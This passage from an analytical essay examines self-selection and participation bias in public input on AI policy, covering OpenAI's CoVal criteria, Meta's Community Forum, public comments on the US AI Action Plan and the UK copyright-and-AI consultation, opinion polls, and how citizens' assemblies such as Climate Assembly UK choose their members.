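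Writing criteria was optional, and people who did it gained influence. Only the author rated a new criterion, because other participants never saw it. In the full version of CoVal, each criterion that an answer meets adds this to the answer's score, before OpenAI adjusts the total to a common scale:

contribution = average rating × fourth root of the number of raters

A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 therefore adds 10 × 1 = 10, the same as a criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average (5 × 2 = 10). One person with strong views and the patience to write them down can thus have as much influence as 16 people with moderate views, provided the criterion isn't removed as unclear or irrelevant.

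A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps at most four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants. One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version includes a request to give relevant Islamic context and another to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The core version omits both, which makes it coherent, but a developer who used it would not know that anyone had wanted the Islamic context.

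The researchers tested whether the criteria predicted people's choices by inviting participants to rank new answers. The rankings came from 685 returning participants and 297 newcomers from 31 countries. Both groups preferred the answer with the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time. The similar results suggest that the criteria are not specific to the people who wrote them. But this is a weak test of participation bias because the newcomers had also agreed to rate chatbots for OpenAI.

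About 315 of the original participants did not take part in the later study. Unlike most nonparticipants, they had already given their opinions, so OpenAI could compare their original rankings with those of the 685 who returned. If the rankings were similar, attrition probably did little to bias the later study. The comparison would still not show what people who declined the first invitation thought.

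### A forum that counted its refusals

In October 2023 Meta held a weekend of online discussions about how chatbots should treat their users. The target population was adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The polling company YouGov surveyed members of its opt-in panels in each country and asked whether they were interested in joining. Some who said yes received an invitation, and the rest formed a control group that answered surveys but did not take part in the discussions. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports how many people remained at each step.

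| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |

Two thirds of those surveyed were not interested, and 61% of those invited did not take part. Chang and colleagues put the overall participation rate at 9.4%, but they count as non-participants the 1,502 interested people whom the organisers put in the control group. If the organisers had invited everyone who was interested and the same share had accepted, about 13% of those surveyed would have taken part. Everyone surveyed had already joined YouGov's panels.

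Chang and colleagues describe the participants as highly representative and say the results apply to each country's general population. To test whether the participants' attitudes were typical, they compared them with the control group's attitudes. But everyone in the control group had also said they were interested in joining, so the comparison could show whether interested people who turned up differed from interested people in general, but not whether interested people differed from uninterested people. The control group is better suited to its main purpose, showing whether the discussions had changed people's minds.

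YouGov had already surveyed the 10,868 people who weren't interested. If that survey asked about chatbots, the organisers have a record of what people who declined think about the subject, which Anthropic and OpenAI lack. Comparing the decliners' answers with the participants' would test for bias at the step where the forum lost the most people.

The forum seems to have attracted people who were already comfortable with chatbots. Before the discussions, 59.5% of the US participants had used ChatGPT or something similar. Seven months earlier, Pew Research Center had found that 14% of US adults had used ChatGPT. Growth in use and the inclusion of other chatbots in Meta's question seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. The gap seems to have remained even after Chang and colleagues weighted their results to match each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education.

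The effect on the forum's conclusions depends on how much users and non-users disagree. Chang and colleagues found that the two groups generally had similar views. Where they differed, non-users were more cautious, and they were much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. Suppose 60% of participants were users, compared with 20% of the public, and users' support for a proposal was 10 percentage points higher than non-users'. The forum would then overstate public support by 4 points, which would matter only in a close vote. If the gap between users and non-users were 40 points, the error would be 16 points.

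The discussions brought the views of users and non-users closer together, which reduces the effect of over-representing users. But they also changed the participants. The share of Americans in the forum who had used a chatbot rose to 71.3%, and the share who thought AI has a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The final results describe the views of people who have had a weekend of briefings and debate, unlike those who declined the invitation.

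An AI company can also invite its own users to an interview or a vote. The target population is then the company's users, which excludes people who avoid chatbots. Those who cancelled their accounts in annoyance may never see the invitation. But the company has a record of how the users who decline behave, which YouGov did not have for people who had never used a chatbot. The company could check whether users who decline log in less often than those who accept, ask about different things or give up on more conversations. If so, it would know that its volunteers were unusual users, but it would still have to ask the others what rules they wanted.

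## Records of public comments on AI policy

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta decided whom to invite, whereas a government consultation is open to everyone. The government publishes questions, sets a deadline and reads the responses. It wants arguments and information that its officials lack, such as what a rule would cost, how people might get round it and who would be worse off.

Officials can learn something new from a single reply to a consultation. During the UK government's consultation on copyright and AI, for example, a group called the Startup Coalition pointed out that many British startups fine-tune existing models for particular tasks. Another 500 letters making the same point would add very little. It also matters little that the coalition chose to write, provided that what it wrote is true. Self-selection becomes a problem when someone counts the replies and treats the totals as a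 measure of what the public wants.

### Who comments on rules and speaks at meetings

Before a US federal agency adopts a rule, it usually publishes a draft and accepts comments. Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 such rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that businesses influenced the final rules and other commenters did not, and that businesses had more influence when they supplied a larger share of the comments. Earlier studies had reached different conclusions. It is also unclear from this finding why agencies listened to businesses, which may have sent more detailed comments.

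The political scientist Maraam Dwidar, whose research features in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies change rules after interest groups comment, especially when the comments come from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. This suggests that agencies do more than count comments, since a count would not reflect how varied the signatories were.

The best evidence on individuals comes from town meetings about housing. In *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) used the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston to record what 3,123 people said about proposals to build more than one home. Of the comments, 63% opposed the project and 15% supported it. Yet in a 2010 statewide vote, 56% of voters in the same towns chose to keep a law that helps developers build affordable housing.

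Part of this gap comes from the difference between the questions. A person can support affordable housing in general and still object to a block of flats next door, as Einstein and colleagues expected many people to do. The referendum's voters were also self-selected. The gap of about 40 points between the two levels of support is therefore not a measurement of participation bias, although participation bias probably accounts for some of it.

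Opponents of new housing have stronger incentives to participate. Neighbours bear the traffic and building noise, while the benefit of slightly cheaper housing is spread across a whole region, and some of the people who would live in the new homes don't live in the town yet. Massachusetts law reinforces this by requiring towns to mail hearing notices to the owners of nearby property, while future tenants receive none.

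The speakers were also older than other voters (59 on average, against 51), and 43% were women, against 51% of registered voters. But age and sex did not predict whether a speaker opposed a project, so the complaints might have been much the same at a meeting with the town's exact mix of ages and sexes.

Making it easier to speak may not make the speakers more representative. Some local governments let people speak remotely during the pandemic and later stopped. In *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) found that ending remote access reduced the number of speakers but did not clearly change who spoke.

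### Ten thousand comments on the US AI Action Plan

On 6 February 2025 the US government asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, a statement of the Trump administration's priorities for AI. Anyone could reply until 15 March. The request said the plan would help sustain American dominance in AI and keep burdensome requirements off private companies. The request did not ask whether people wanted less AI, but thousands wrote in to say they did.

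The official record, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, contains 10,068 responses. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, says it first removed "duplicative or non-responsive submissions". It doesn't say how many, so outsiders can't tell whether this step removed most of the letters from a letter-writing campaign or none.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, used AI to sort the submissions and described the results in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Individuals sent 9,313 of the submissions, or about 93%, and around 95% of those concerned AI and copyright, often the effect on artists. Individuals writing about copyright therefore sent roughly 88% of all submissions. About 40% of the individuals gave no name or an obvious pseudonym, so it is hard to tell whether some people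 wrote more than once.

IFP wanted to help officials find good policy ideas quickly, but over 90% of the individual submissions were negative, extremely short and, in its judgement, without substance. It therefore selected the 721 submissions from organisations, which it considered most likely to contain policy ideas, and extracted 4,784 recommendations from them. It then tagged each recommendation with the topics it touched, out of 20, and grouped those that called for much the same action.

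Selecting submissions by authorship, as IFP did, is a sensible way to look for ideas, but authorship is only a rough guide to substance. If slightly over 90% of the individual comments were short and negative, up to 900 were not, which is more than all the organisational submissions combined. Some of these may have been short and positive, but others may have contained proposals as detailed as any trade association's, and IFP's selection left them out.

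The selection also changed what the record appeared to be about. The most popular topics among the organisations' recommendations were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. Infrastructure accounted for 1,129 recommendations, nearly a quarter of the total, including some on power lines and permits for data centres. Copyright was still prominent but no longer dominated. IFP's title refers to what "America" thinks, but counting submissions gives a different answer from counting recommendations, and neither count describes Americans who sent nothing.

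*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) classified the same 10,068 responses with a different language model and a much looser filter. The model was told to keep any comment that expressed a substantive opinion on AI policy. It discarded only 485, whereas IFP had found more than 8,000 individual comments insubstantial. If an individual had written that chatbots should not give advice, IFP would have left the comment out of its recommendations because it came from an individual, while the Harvard team's model might well have kept it.

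One of the 485 discarded comments called AI a scam with no place in America's future. Carvão and colleagues say they removed such comments because they offered nothing constructive, not to judge the views expressed. That suits a study of proposals, but anyone using the filtered data to estimate public opinion would miss some of the firmest opponents of AI.

The model also had to assign each remaining comment to one or two of six worldviews, such as "Accelerationist" and "Safety Advocate", none of which means "against AI". In 463 cases it found no valid second label. Carvão and colleagues describe these comments as deeply sceptical, with many calling the use of creative work theft. Before the full run, they had compared two language models, which agreed on about 85% of worldviews. The models may have agreed because their labels were right or because both used the same unsuitable list of categories.

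Meng's work shows that volume alone can't make a sample representative, yet Carvão and colleagues say that the volume of responses offers "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI". The team used a machine to process most of the responses. The 45 that team members read in depth all came from organisations, including Google, PepsiCo and the Association of American Universities.

### The UK consultation on copyright and AI

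AI developers train models on huge quantities of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. Between 17 December 2024 and 25 February 2025, the UK government invited views on four options for how copyright law should apply to this training, and said which one it preferred. It received 11,520 responses, about 10,100 through its online form and the rest by email. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the online results.

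| Option | Share of online respondents |
|---|---|
| Require developers to get a licence in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Let developers use works unless the owner opts out (the government's preference) | 3% |
| Let developers use works, with no opt-out | 0.5% |
| No preference given | 1.5% |

The department says that the emails generally expressed the same sentiments, although not all of them named an option. About 80 officials read an average of about 144 responses each, because the government had promised that a human would analyse every response without using AI.

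Press reports soon presented the respondents' views as those of the public. TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* reported that the plan had the support of "just 3% of public respondents", but its headline gave the figure as 3% of the public. The department was more careful, attributing the split partly to the large number of creators and creative businesses that had replied. Most respondents from the creative industries wanted licensing in all cases, while most from the technology sector preferred one of the two exceptions. A different mix of respondents would therefore have produced a different result.

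Campaigners had worked hard to get that response. The composer Ed Newton-Rex organised a protest album of 12 silent tracks, recorded in empty studios and performance spaces. According to IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025), the track titles together read "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI Companies". Other groups circulated template letters and ready-made answers to the survey. The department counted over 3,000 responses based on templates, which it describes as just under a third of the total. Since 3,000 would be only 26% of the total, the true number may be closer to 3,700.

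Template responses cannot account for the 88% who favoured licensing. Even in the extreme case where a third of the 11,520 responses were templates, all submitted through the online form and all choosing licensing, removing them would leave about 6,300 online responses, of which 81% would still favour licensing and about 5% the government's preferred option. The remaining responses would still not be representative, because the respondents had selected themselves and many may have heard about the consultation from the same campaigns before writing their own letters.

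A single response can represent many people. In its *BCC Copyright and AI Submission*, the British Copyright Council claims to represent the voices of more than 500,000 creators and performers. If officials counted this response as half a million, it would outweigh all the others combined by more than 40 to 1. They would also count some people twice, because members of the council's constituent bodies could reply for themselves. About 8,900 online respondents chose licensing. Even if all of them were creators represented by the council, more than 98% of that group would not have responded online. It seems likely that most of them agreed with their colleagues who did, but the consultation did not measure their views.

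### What opinion polls found

Polls reach people who would never answer a consultation, and they provide no evidence that the public took the opposite view from the commenters. In May 2024, YouGov (2024) asked 12,841 US adults about training on copyrighted material. In the UK, a publisher commissioned a YouGov poll of 2,221 adults, described in InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*. CCIA, a trade body for technology companies, then commissioned a poll from Freshwater Strategy and announced the findings in *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026).

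| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US | Whether AI companies should be allowed to train on the open internet, including "large amounts of copyrighted data" | 20% should, 44% should not |
| YouGov for the publisher, UK | Whether companies should pay for what they have used from content creators | 67% should, 9% should not |
| Freshwater Strategy for the trade body, UK | Whether to let AI models learn from publicly available online content | Supporters ahead by 14 percentage points |

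YouGov draws its samples from opt-in panels, as it did for Meta's forum, so its respondents are also self-selected. But probably few of them joined a panel because they had a complaint about copyright.

The US poll leans the same way as the comments on the AI Action Plan. Among people who took a side, 69% opposed unrestricted training. However, 36% of the sample took no side, and they had no reason to write to the White House. The 95% figure for individual comments shows which subject people chose to write about when the government's request named intellectual property as one of several possible topics. The poll, by contrast, asked everyone about the subject, nine months before the request, so it doesn't show how many Americans would have raised it themselves.

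In the UK, 88% of people who took a side in the publisher's poll wanted companies to pay, and 88% of the online vote in the consultation was for licensing in all cases. The match is a coincidence, because people can want payment without wanting licences in all cases. India's government, for example, has considered a scheme that would let developers use any lawfully accessed work without asking the owner but require them to pay into a common fund. That might satisfy someone who thinks creators deserve payment, but not a novelist who doesn't want her books used at any price.

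The trade body's question mentioned neither copyright nor payment. It described the material as publicly available "websites, blogs, news articles, forums, and images", and described models as learning from it. The two British polls don't contradict each other, because someone could agree both that models should learn from such material and that their developers should pay for it. The organization that commissioned each poll had an interest in the answer and got the one it wanted. Neither poll asked people to choose between the four options in the consultation.

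The trade body's figures also reveal a sharp division that its announcement doesn't mention. Among AI users, supporters led by 37 points. If these users are the 68% of voters who said they used AI assistants, the figures for everyone else follow:

0.68 × 37 + 0.32 × (lead among non-users) = 14

Among non-users, opponents led supporters by about 35 points. CCIA expects support to grow as more people use AI, which would happen if using AI makes people like it more. But people who already like AI may be more likely to use it, in which case those who start later could remain less enthusiastic. A public consultation that drew mainly on AI users would probably have produced a very different result from one that drew mainly on authors.

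The polls suggest that many people in both countries sympathised with creators, but that the public was less unanimous than the consultation's respondents and far more likely to have no opinion. It is unknown how many people would have picked "licensing in all cases" from the government's list.

### What the two governments did next

In March 2026 the UK government dropped the option it had preferred. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the decision to "the strong views from the consultation", gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in the AI sector and abroad.

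The government did not adopt the option that 88% had chosen in the consultation. It said it would not reform copyright law until it was confident of the effects, and that it would gather more evidence and consider other approaches. For now the law stays unchanged, which was the first choice of 7% of online respondents.

"Strong views" could refer to the number of objections, their quality, or both. Creators argued that an opt-out would be impractical. Some AI developers and researchers also disliked the proposal, but because they thought it was stricter than the rules in competing countries. Since both sides raised serious objections, officials might have abandoned the plan even if they had received 500 letters instead of 11,520.

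Other pressures were building while the consultation was open. Copyright and AI became a major subject of debate in Parliament as it considered a bill on the use of data. The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to report on all four options within nine months. More copyright cases went to court in the US, and the market for licensing works to AI companies grew. The National Law Review attributes the consultation result to a "well-coordinated campaign" by rights holders. That is a reasonable explanation for the numbers, but the campaign also reached newspapers and politicians, so it could have changed the policy even if nobody had counted the responses.

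The US administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The IAPP, an association for people who work in privacy and AI governance, compared the plan with the 755 comments from organisations. The plan included several common requests, such as investment in energy supply and AI education. It did not mention copyright, and it left out two other popular requests: a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. It also gave high priority to opposing "woke AI", which only a few organisations had asked for.

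This pattern suggests that the administration took up comments that suited its existing aims. It had committed itself to American dominance in AI before it asked for comments, and it might have backed new power stations without them. The plan's omission of copyright doesn't prove that 8,800 comments on the subject had no effect. When he launched the plan, President Trump argued that copyright enforcement should not go so far as to hold back innovation, and his officials could have written that view into the plan. They may have left it out because the subject was so contentious, in which case the comments had some effect, or because they thought it a matter for the courts.

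The British and American governments received a similar number of comments, mostly from people worried about creative work, but only the British government changed course. It had put forward a specific proposal that people could reject, and Parliament had forced it to explain itself, while the American request had no copyright proposal to withdraw. Two cases that differ in so many ways can't show whether the number of comments mattered, or how much.

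A government could test how much repeated comments influence its officials by splitting its staff into two teams. One team would read every response, including repeats, and the other would read each distinct argument once, without being told how many people had made it. Any difference between the policies the teams recommended would show the effect of repetition on officials, but not its effect on ministers who read about the comments in newspapers.

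### Whether campaigns distort a consultation

Critics of organised campaigns have a good argument against relying on the percentages of responses. Only groups with a mailing list, such as a union or trade association, can add thousands of responses in a week. The UK government acknowledges that the AI users who replied, such as researchers and cultural heritage organisations, may not reflect the full range of sectors that use AI. A physiotherapist who saves an hour a day by dictating notes to an AI tool has a small interest in how developers train such tools, but she probably doesn't think of it as a copyright matter, and nobody sends her a template response to submit.

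People with a lot to lose from a policy have an obvious reason to comment on it, and a government that asks who would suffer should expect to hear from them. In a survey described in the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 39% of published novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 59% said they knew developers had used their work without permission or payment. Novelists who are angry about AI may have been more likely to answer that survey too, but even much lower figures would mean real losses for people the government's proposal directly affected.

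Organising also allows people with little time or legal knowledge to take part. The topics in the British consultation included transparency rules, technical standards and licensing, and a session musician could easily have given up on the form. A template gives her roughly the help that Google gets from its policy department. Technology companies also run campaigns, through trade bodies that commission polls and submissions that lawyers have polished. These look less like campaigns only because they arrive as one long document instead of 3,000 short ones.

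Discarding template responses would penalise the people who most needed help responding, and keeping them does no harm to a consultation meant to gather arguments. An official can read the template once, note who sent it, and look for anything the senders added about their own work. The UK government says many responses repeated the templates or built on them. These additions may be the most useful part, because a campaign's organisers can't supply, for example, an illustrator's account of the commissions she has lost.

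The number of copies of a template comment shows that at least that many people cared enough to send it. It is weak evidence of how much each of them cared, because sending a template takes so little effort, and it provides no information about people who didn't receive one. Officials who want to know what those people think will have to approach them directly, perhaps by drawing names at random.

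## Recruiting people who would not volunteer

Drawing names at random stops volunteers, campaigners and panel companies from deciding who is asked. But the people selected can still refuse, so an organiser also needs a way to persuade them, or at least to find out how they differ from those who accept.

### Stratified samples and quotas

In Ruth's town, 100 of the 1,000 adults strongly oppose letting the chatbot give advice and 900 mildly favour it. Suppose the developer wants a stratified random sample of 50 adults. It divides a list of all 1,000 into groups that don't overlap, such as the 500 people under 50 and the 500 aged 50 or over. It gives each group places in proportion to its size, which here means 25 each. Then it draws 25 names at random from each group and tries to get an answer from those 50 people and nobody else. Every adult has a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so on average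 five of the 50 will be opponents, which matches their 10% share of the town's adults.

Quota sampling uses the same groups and the same number of places but needs no list. The developer advertises, accepts whoever is willing, and closes each group once it has 25 people. The two samples would have the same age breakdown, but the developer can count and investigate refusals only in the stratified sample. In a quota sample, the next volunteer fills the place and the refusal isn't recorded.

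Age quotas correct a sample's age distribution but may not correct any other bias. Suppose 10% of each age group opposes a rule, people over 50 are twice as likely to volunteer as younger people, and opponents of any age are 15 times as likely to volunteer as supporters of the same age. Age quotas would correct the overrepresentation of people over 50, but opponents would still make up 62.5% of the sample.

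| | Under 50 | 50 or over | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents who volunteer | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 30 of 100 |
| Supporters who volunteer | 6 of 450 | 12 of 450 | 18 of 900 |

Without quotas, two thirds of the participants are 50 or over. If the developer takes 16 volunteers from each age group, the ages match the town's, but on average 10 of the 16 in each group are opponents, so the result is still 62.5% against. Quotas for sex, income and region would fail in the same way if opponents were equally common and equally keen to volunteer in every group.

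Quotas help when the groups disagree. If all 100 opponents were 50 or over, and people volunteered at the original rates of 30% and 2%, taking equal numbers from each age group would lower the measured opposition from 62.5% to about 39%, leaving more than half of the error.

Random selection doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the developer draws 500 names at random from the list and those people take part at the same rates as the volunteers, 15 opponents and 9 supporters will answer, so opponents will again make up 62.5% of the responses. But the developer will know which 476 people didn't answer and can contact them again.

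Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested whether quotas on other characteristics can replace a quota on an opinion. They used a computer to draw panels of 40 from 1,151 UK survey respondents, 250 panels for each set of quotas, and compared each panel's concern about climate change with that of all 1,151. In panels drawn at random, about 9.4% of the seats, or nearly four in 40, would have had to go to people with a different level of concern to match the whole group. Quotas on seven demographic characteristics did no better (9.5%), and adding political party barely helped (9.1%), although party and concern were related. A quota on concern itself cut that share to 3.5%.

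These panels came from the same people they were supposed to match, so the experiment measured imbalance due to chance, not self-selection. If a volunteer pool has too many older people, an age quota could still remove some of the opinion bias, as it did when all the opponents were over 50.

To set a quota on the opinion itself, such as reserving 10% of the places for opponents of the rule, the developer would already need to know that 10% of the town opposes the rule. If a reliable survey had already measured a related attitude, such as general worry about AI, the developer could set a quota on that instead.

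### How citizens' assemblies choose their members

A citizens' assembly brings together a panel of ordinary people to study an issue and make recommendations. Organisers usually select the panel in two stages (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026, *Maximally Random Sortition*). They first invite a large random sample of the public, and the people who accept form a pool. A computer then draws the panel from the pool at random, subject to quotas.

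Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned an assembly of this kind, Climate Assembly UK, to discuss how the UK should reach net zero emissions. In November 2019 the assembly began sending letters to 30,000 households. It chose 80% of the addresses from the whole country and 20% from the most deprived areas, where it expected fewer replies. According to its report, *The path to net zero*, 1,748 people said they were interested, equal to 5.8% of the letters. A computer chose 110 of them, and 108 turned up.

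The quotas covered age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, whether people lived in a town or the countryside, and, unusually, how concerned they were about climate change. The organisers used an Ipsos MORI poll to estimate how concerned the population was.

| Concern about climate change | Seats out of 108 that would match the poll | Actual members |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 55.9 | 53 |
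| Fairly concerned | 35.9 | 35 |
| Not very concerned | 10.0 | 16 |
| Not at all concerned | 5.5 | 3 |

The assembly had so few unconcerned members because hardly any had volunteered. In *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,715 of the volunteers and found only four who were "not at all concerned". They calculated that this group's proportional share of the panel was 6.5 seats. They estimate that the letters reached about 60,000 eligible people, since most households contain more than one. By their figures, about 3,500 of these people would have been not at all concerned, so roughly one in 900 of them volunteered, compared with one in 35 of everyone invited. Of the 1,000 pools they simulated, 754 contained fewer than the six unconcerned people needed to fill the quota.

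The organisers partly made up for this by combining the two less concerned groups and choosing extra people from them, who in practice were "not very concerned". This kept the assembly from leaning towards people who were worried about climate change. But someone who gives climate change little thought may want different policies from someone who thinks it is nonsense.

The assembly also leaned towards the Green Party, because no quota covered party support. *Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK* (Elstub, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) reports that 18.3% of members felt closest to the Greens, who had received votes from 1.8% of eligible voters in the 2019 election. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because many people who feel close to a small party vote for a bigger one, and the 1.8% is a share of all eligible voters, including those who didn't vote. Even so, Green supporters were probably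 more willing to give up their weekends for a climate assembly.

Climate Assembly UK chose both its invitees and its final members at random, but it drew the members only from people who had already said yes. It calls this second draw "random stratified sampling", though the term suits the invitations better. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes such pools as usually "highly self-selected on important demographic and ideological dimensions".

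Elstub and colleagues recommend telling people as little as possible about the topic when inviting them. This is promising for AI, because people who don't know the topic is chatbots can't decline because of their views about them. Anthropic did nearly the opposite when it screened for people who followed AI. Some people will leave once the organiser announces the topic, but the organiser will already have their answers to the recruitment questions and can check whether they differed from those who stayed.

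### Adjusting the draw for reluctance

If an organiser knew how likely each person was to volunteer, it could offset the differences in the final draw. Flanigan and colleagues proposed this in 2020. A volunteer's chance of a place is:

places × (1 ÷ own probability of volunteering) ÷ total of (1 ÷ probability) for all volunteers

In Ruth's town, 1 ÷ probability is 3.33 for an opponent and 50 for a supporter, which adds up to 1,000 across the 30 opponents and 18 supporters who volunteered. With ten places to fill, each opponent who volunteered has a 3.3% chance of getting one and each supporter who volunteered has a 50% chance. The panel will therefore have, on average, one opponent and nine supporters, the same proportions as the town.

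Organisers don't know these probabilities and have no data on the people who ignored the letter. For Climate Assembly UK, Flanigan and colleagues compared the volunteers with 1,915 respondents to the European Social Survey, who stood in for the whole population. In their model, everyone starts with the same probability of volunteering, which they estimated at 8.8%, and each characteristic, such as age group or education, multiplies it by a factor of at most 1. Someone whose education and region each halved it would have a 2.2% probability of volunteering. Highly educated, older and urban people were the most likely to volunteer.

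The researchers then simulated the whole process on a population of 60 million. Their method gave everyone close to the same chance of reaching the panel. The method the assembly's recruiters used at the time gave some people less than half an equal chance and others 1.3 times an equal chance. But the simulated people volunteered with exactly the probabilities the researchers had estimated, so the simulation tested the draw, not the accuracy of those estimates.

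The method assumes that everyone has some chance of volunteering and that this chance depends only on characteristics the organiser has recorded. If the developer in Ruth's town recorded only age, it would estimate a 3.2% chance of volunteering for younger people and 6.4% for older ones. It would then give each younger volunteer twice an older volunteer's chance of a place, and the panel would be 62.5% against, as it was with age quotas. Recording the opinion helps only if enough people who hold it volunteer. Flanigan and colleagues left climate concern out of their main analysis because the pool contained only four unconcerned people. When they included it, they simulated inviting 600,000 people instead of 60,000 to give everyone a nearly equal chance of a place.

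Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, instead aimed to treat volunteers as equally as the quotas allow. Quotas make some inequality unavoidable. If young people make up a tenth of the pool but must fill a quarter of the seats, they need a better chance of selection than older volunteers. The algorithm, LEXIMIN, assigns probabilities to a set of panels that meet the quotas, making the lowest chance of serving among the volunteers as high as possible. It then does the same for the next lowest chance, and so on, before drawing one panel.

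Flanigan and colleagues tested LEXIMIN on data from ten real assemblies. In nine of them, an older method had given some volunteers almost no chance of selection. For example, in a pool of 1,727 people competing for 110 places, where an equal chance would have been 6.4% each, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance from at most 0.03% to 2.6%.

LEXIMIN is fairer to volunteers, but it doesn't correct for reluctance that nobody has recorded. With no quotas, it would give all 48 volunteers in Ruth's town the same chance of selection, and on average 62.5% of the panel would oppose the rule. The 2020 method would favour a reluctant supporter over an eager opponent if the organiser could tell them apart.

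De Azevedo and Gölz point out that LEXIMIN and similar algorithms also spread the probability over only a few panels, so many combinations of people can never serve together. Their algorithm chooses with equal probability among all the panels that meet the quotas. When they dropped one category of quotas, such as age, its panels were more likely to meet the dropped quotas by chance. This could help with a characteristic that nobody thought to record, provided the pool includes people who have it.

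### Payment, reminders and follow-up

Payment should work best on people who have the time but see no reason to take part, which describes much of the indifferent majority. It probably works less well on people who distrust the organiser, some of whom may see it as a bribe. Climate Assembly UK paid members £150 a weekend and covered travel, food and childcare. Its response rate was within the usual 3–7% for British assemblies. Because it offered everybody the same amount, we can't tell how many people came for the money or what views those people held.

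An organiser can learn more by varying the payment at random, as Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) recommend in *Selection in Surveys*. Say the developer offers $5 to a random half of Ruth's town and $50 to the other half. The $5 group takes part at the old rates, so 15 opponents and 9 supporters answer. In the $50 group, the rates rise to 40% for opponents and 22% for supporters, so 20 opponents and 99 supporters answer. Opponents make up 62.5% of those who answer in the $5 group and 17% in the $50 group. Because the split is random, the two halves of the town should hold much the same opinions. The gap therefore shows that willingness to take part is related to opinion, as long as the money itself doesn't change what people say.

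Dutz and colleagues also had information about people who never answered, which AI developers lack. They linked a survey about work to administrative records covering the whole population and found large differences in employment outcomes between participants and non-participants. The differences persisted after they corrected for the characteristics they could observe. This is good evidence that two people with the same observed characteristics can differ in ways that affect whether they answer a survey, although the survey was about work rather than opinions about chatbots.

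Reminders reach people who forgot, were busy that week or threw the letter away unread. The late answers can also help in estimating the views of people who never respond. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) offers a method for extrapolating to them from early and late respondents. If a reminder raised both participation rates in Ruth's town by ten percentage points, it would bring in 10 more opponents and 90 more supporters. Opposition would then be 62.5% among the early respondents and 10% among the late ones. A developer who noticed the drop could reasonably guess that most of the people who never answered were supporters too, and in this example 93% of them would be.

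Both techniques can miss the bias. If a bigger payment or a reminder doubles both sides' participation rates, opposition among participants stays at 62.5%. The developer may conclude that the volunteers were representative, even though 96% of the people who still haven't participated are supporters.

Recruiting by post, by phone or in person reaches people who would never see an online advertisement. This probably matters more for AI than for most subjects, because people who avoid the internet are likely to have unusual views about chatbots, or at least little experience of them. Climate Assembly UK sent its invitations by post, accepted replies by phone, and provided technical support when the pandemic moved its meetings online. These measures remove practical obstacles, but people who think the exercise is a sham can still refuse.

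Following up a random sample of refusers is the most direct way to learn what they think. In Ruth's town, 70 of the 952 people who didn't take part oppose the rule. The developer could pick 200 of them at random, spend its remaining budget on home visits and larger payments, and ask a single question instead of using a long form. If all 200 answered, about 15 would oppose the rule. Applying that share to all 952 gives about 70 opponents, and adding the 30 who volunteered gives the correct total of about 100.

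Some of the 200 will refuse again. If a third do, about 317 of the town's adults remain unaccounted for. Ignoring sampling error, opposition in the town must then lie between 8%, if none of the 317 oppose the rule, and 39%, if they all do. That range is wide, but it rules out a majority against the rule without assuming anything about what the remaining refusers think, which none of the other techniques can do.

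The cost is high, and a reluctant person who finally gives in may say anything to get the interviewer off the doorstep.

### When the people recruited have no opinion

Non-attitudes, which are answers people give without having a real opinion, are the best argument against pursuing indifferent people. Suppose the developer persuades all 1,000 adults to vote, but 400 of the 900 supporters turn out to have no view and answer at random. About 200 of them vote each way, so the result is about 30% against. If all 400 instead click the first option on the screen, and that option is "no", the vote is tied.

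Indifferent people can therefore distort a result, especially if they all respond to the same quirk of the form. But even with random answers from 400 people, the developer gets much closer to the truth than the 62.5% it got from volunteers. Random answers distort a result mainly by pulling it towards an even split, whereas participation bias can move it towards any value.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who asked the same people the same political questions months apart and found that many gave essentially random answers. They are mainly concerned with judgements about values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral, and accept that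 people often have stable preferences when one chatbot answer is clearly better than another.

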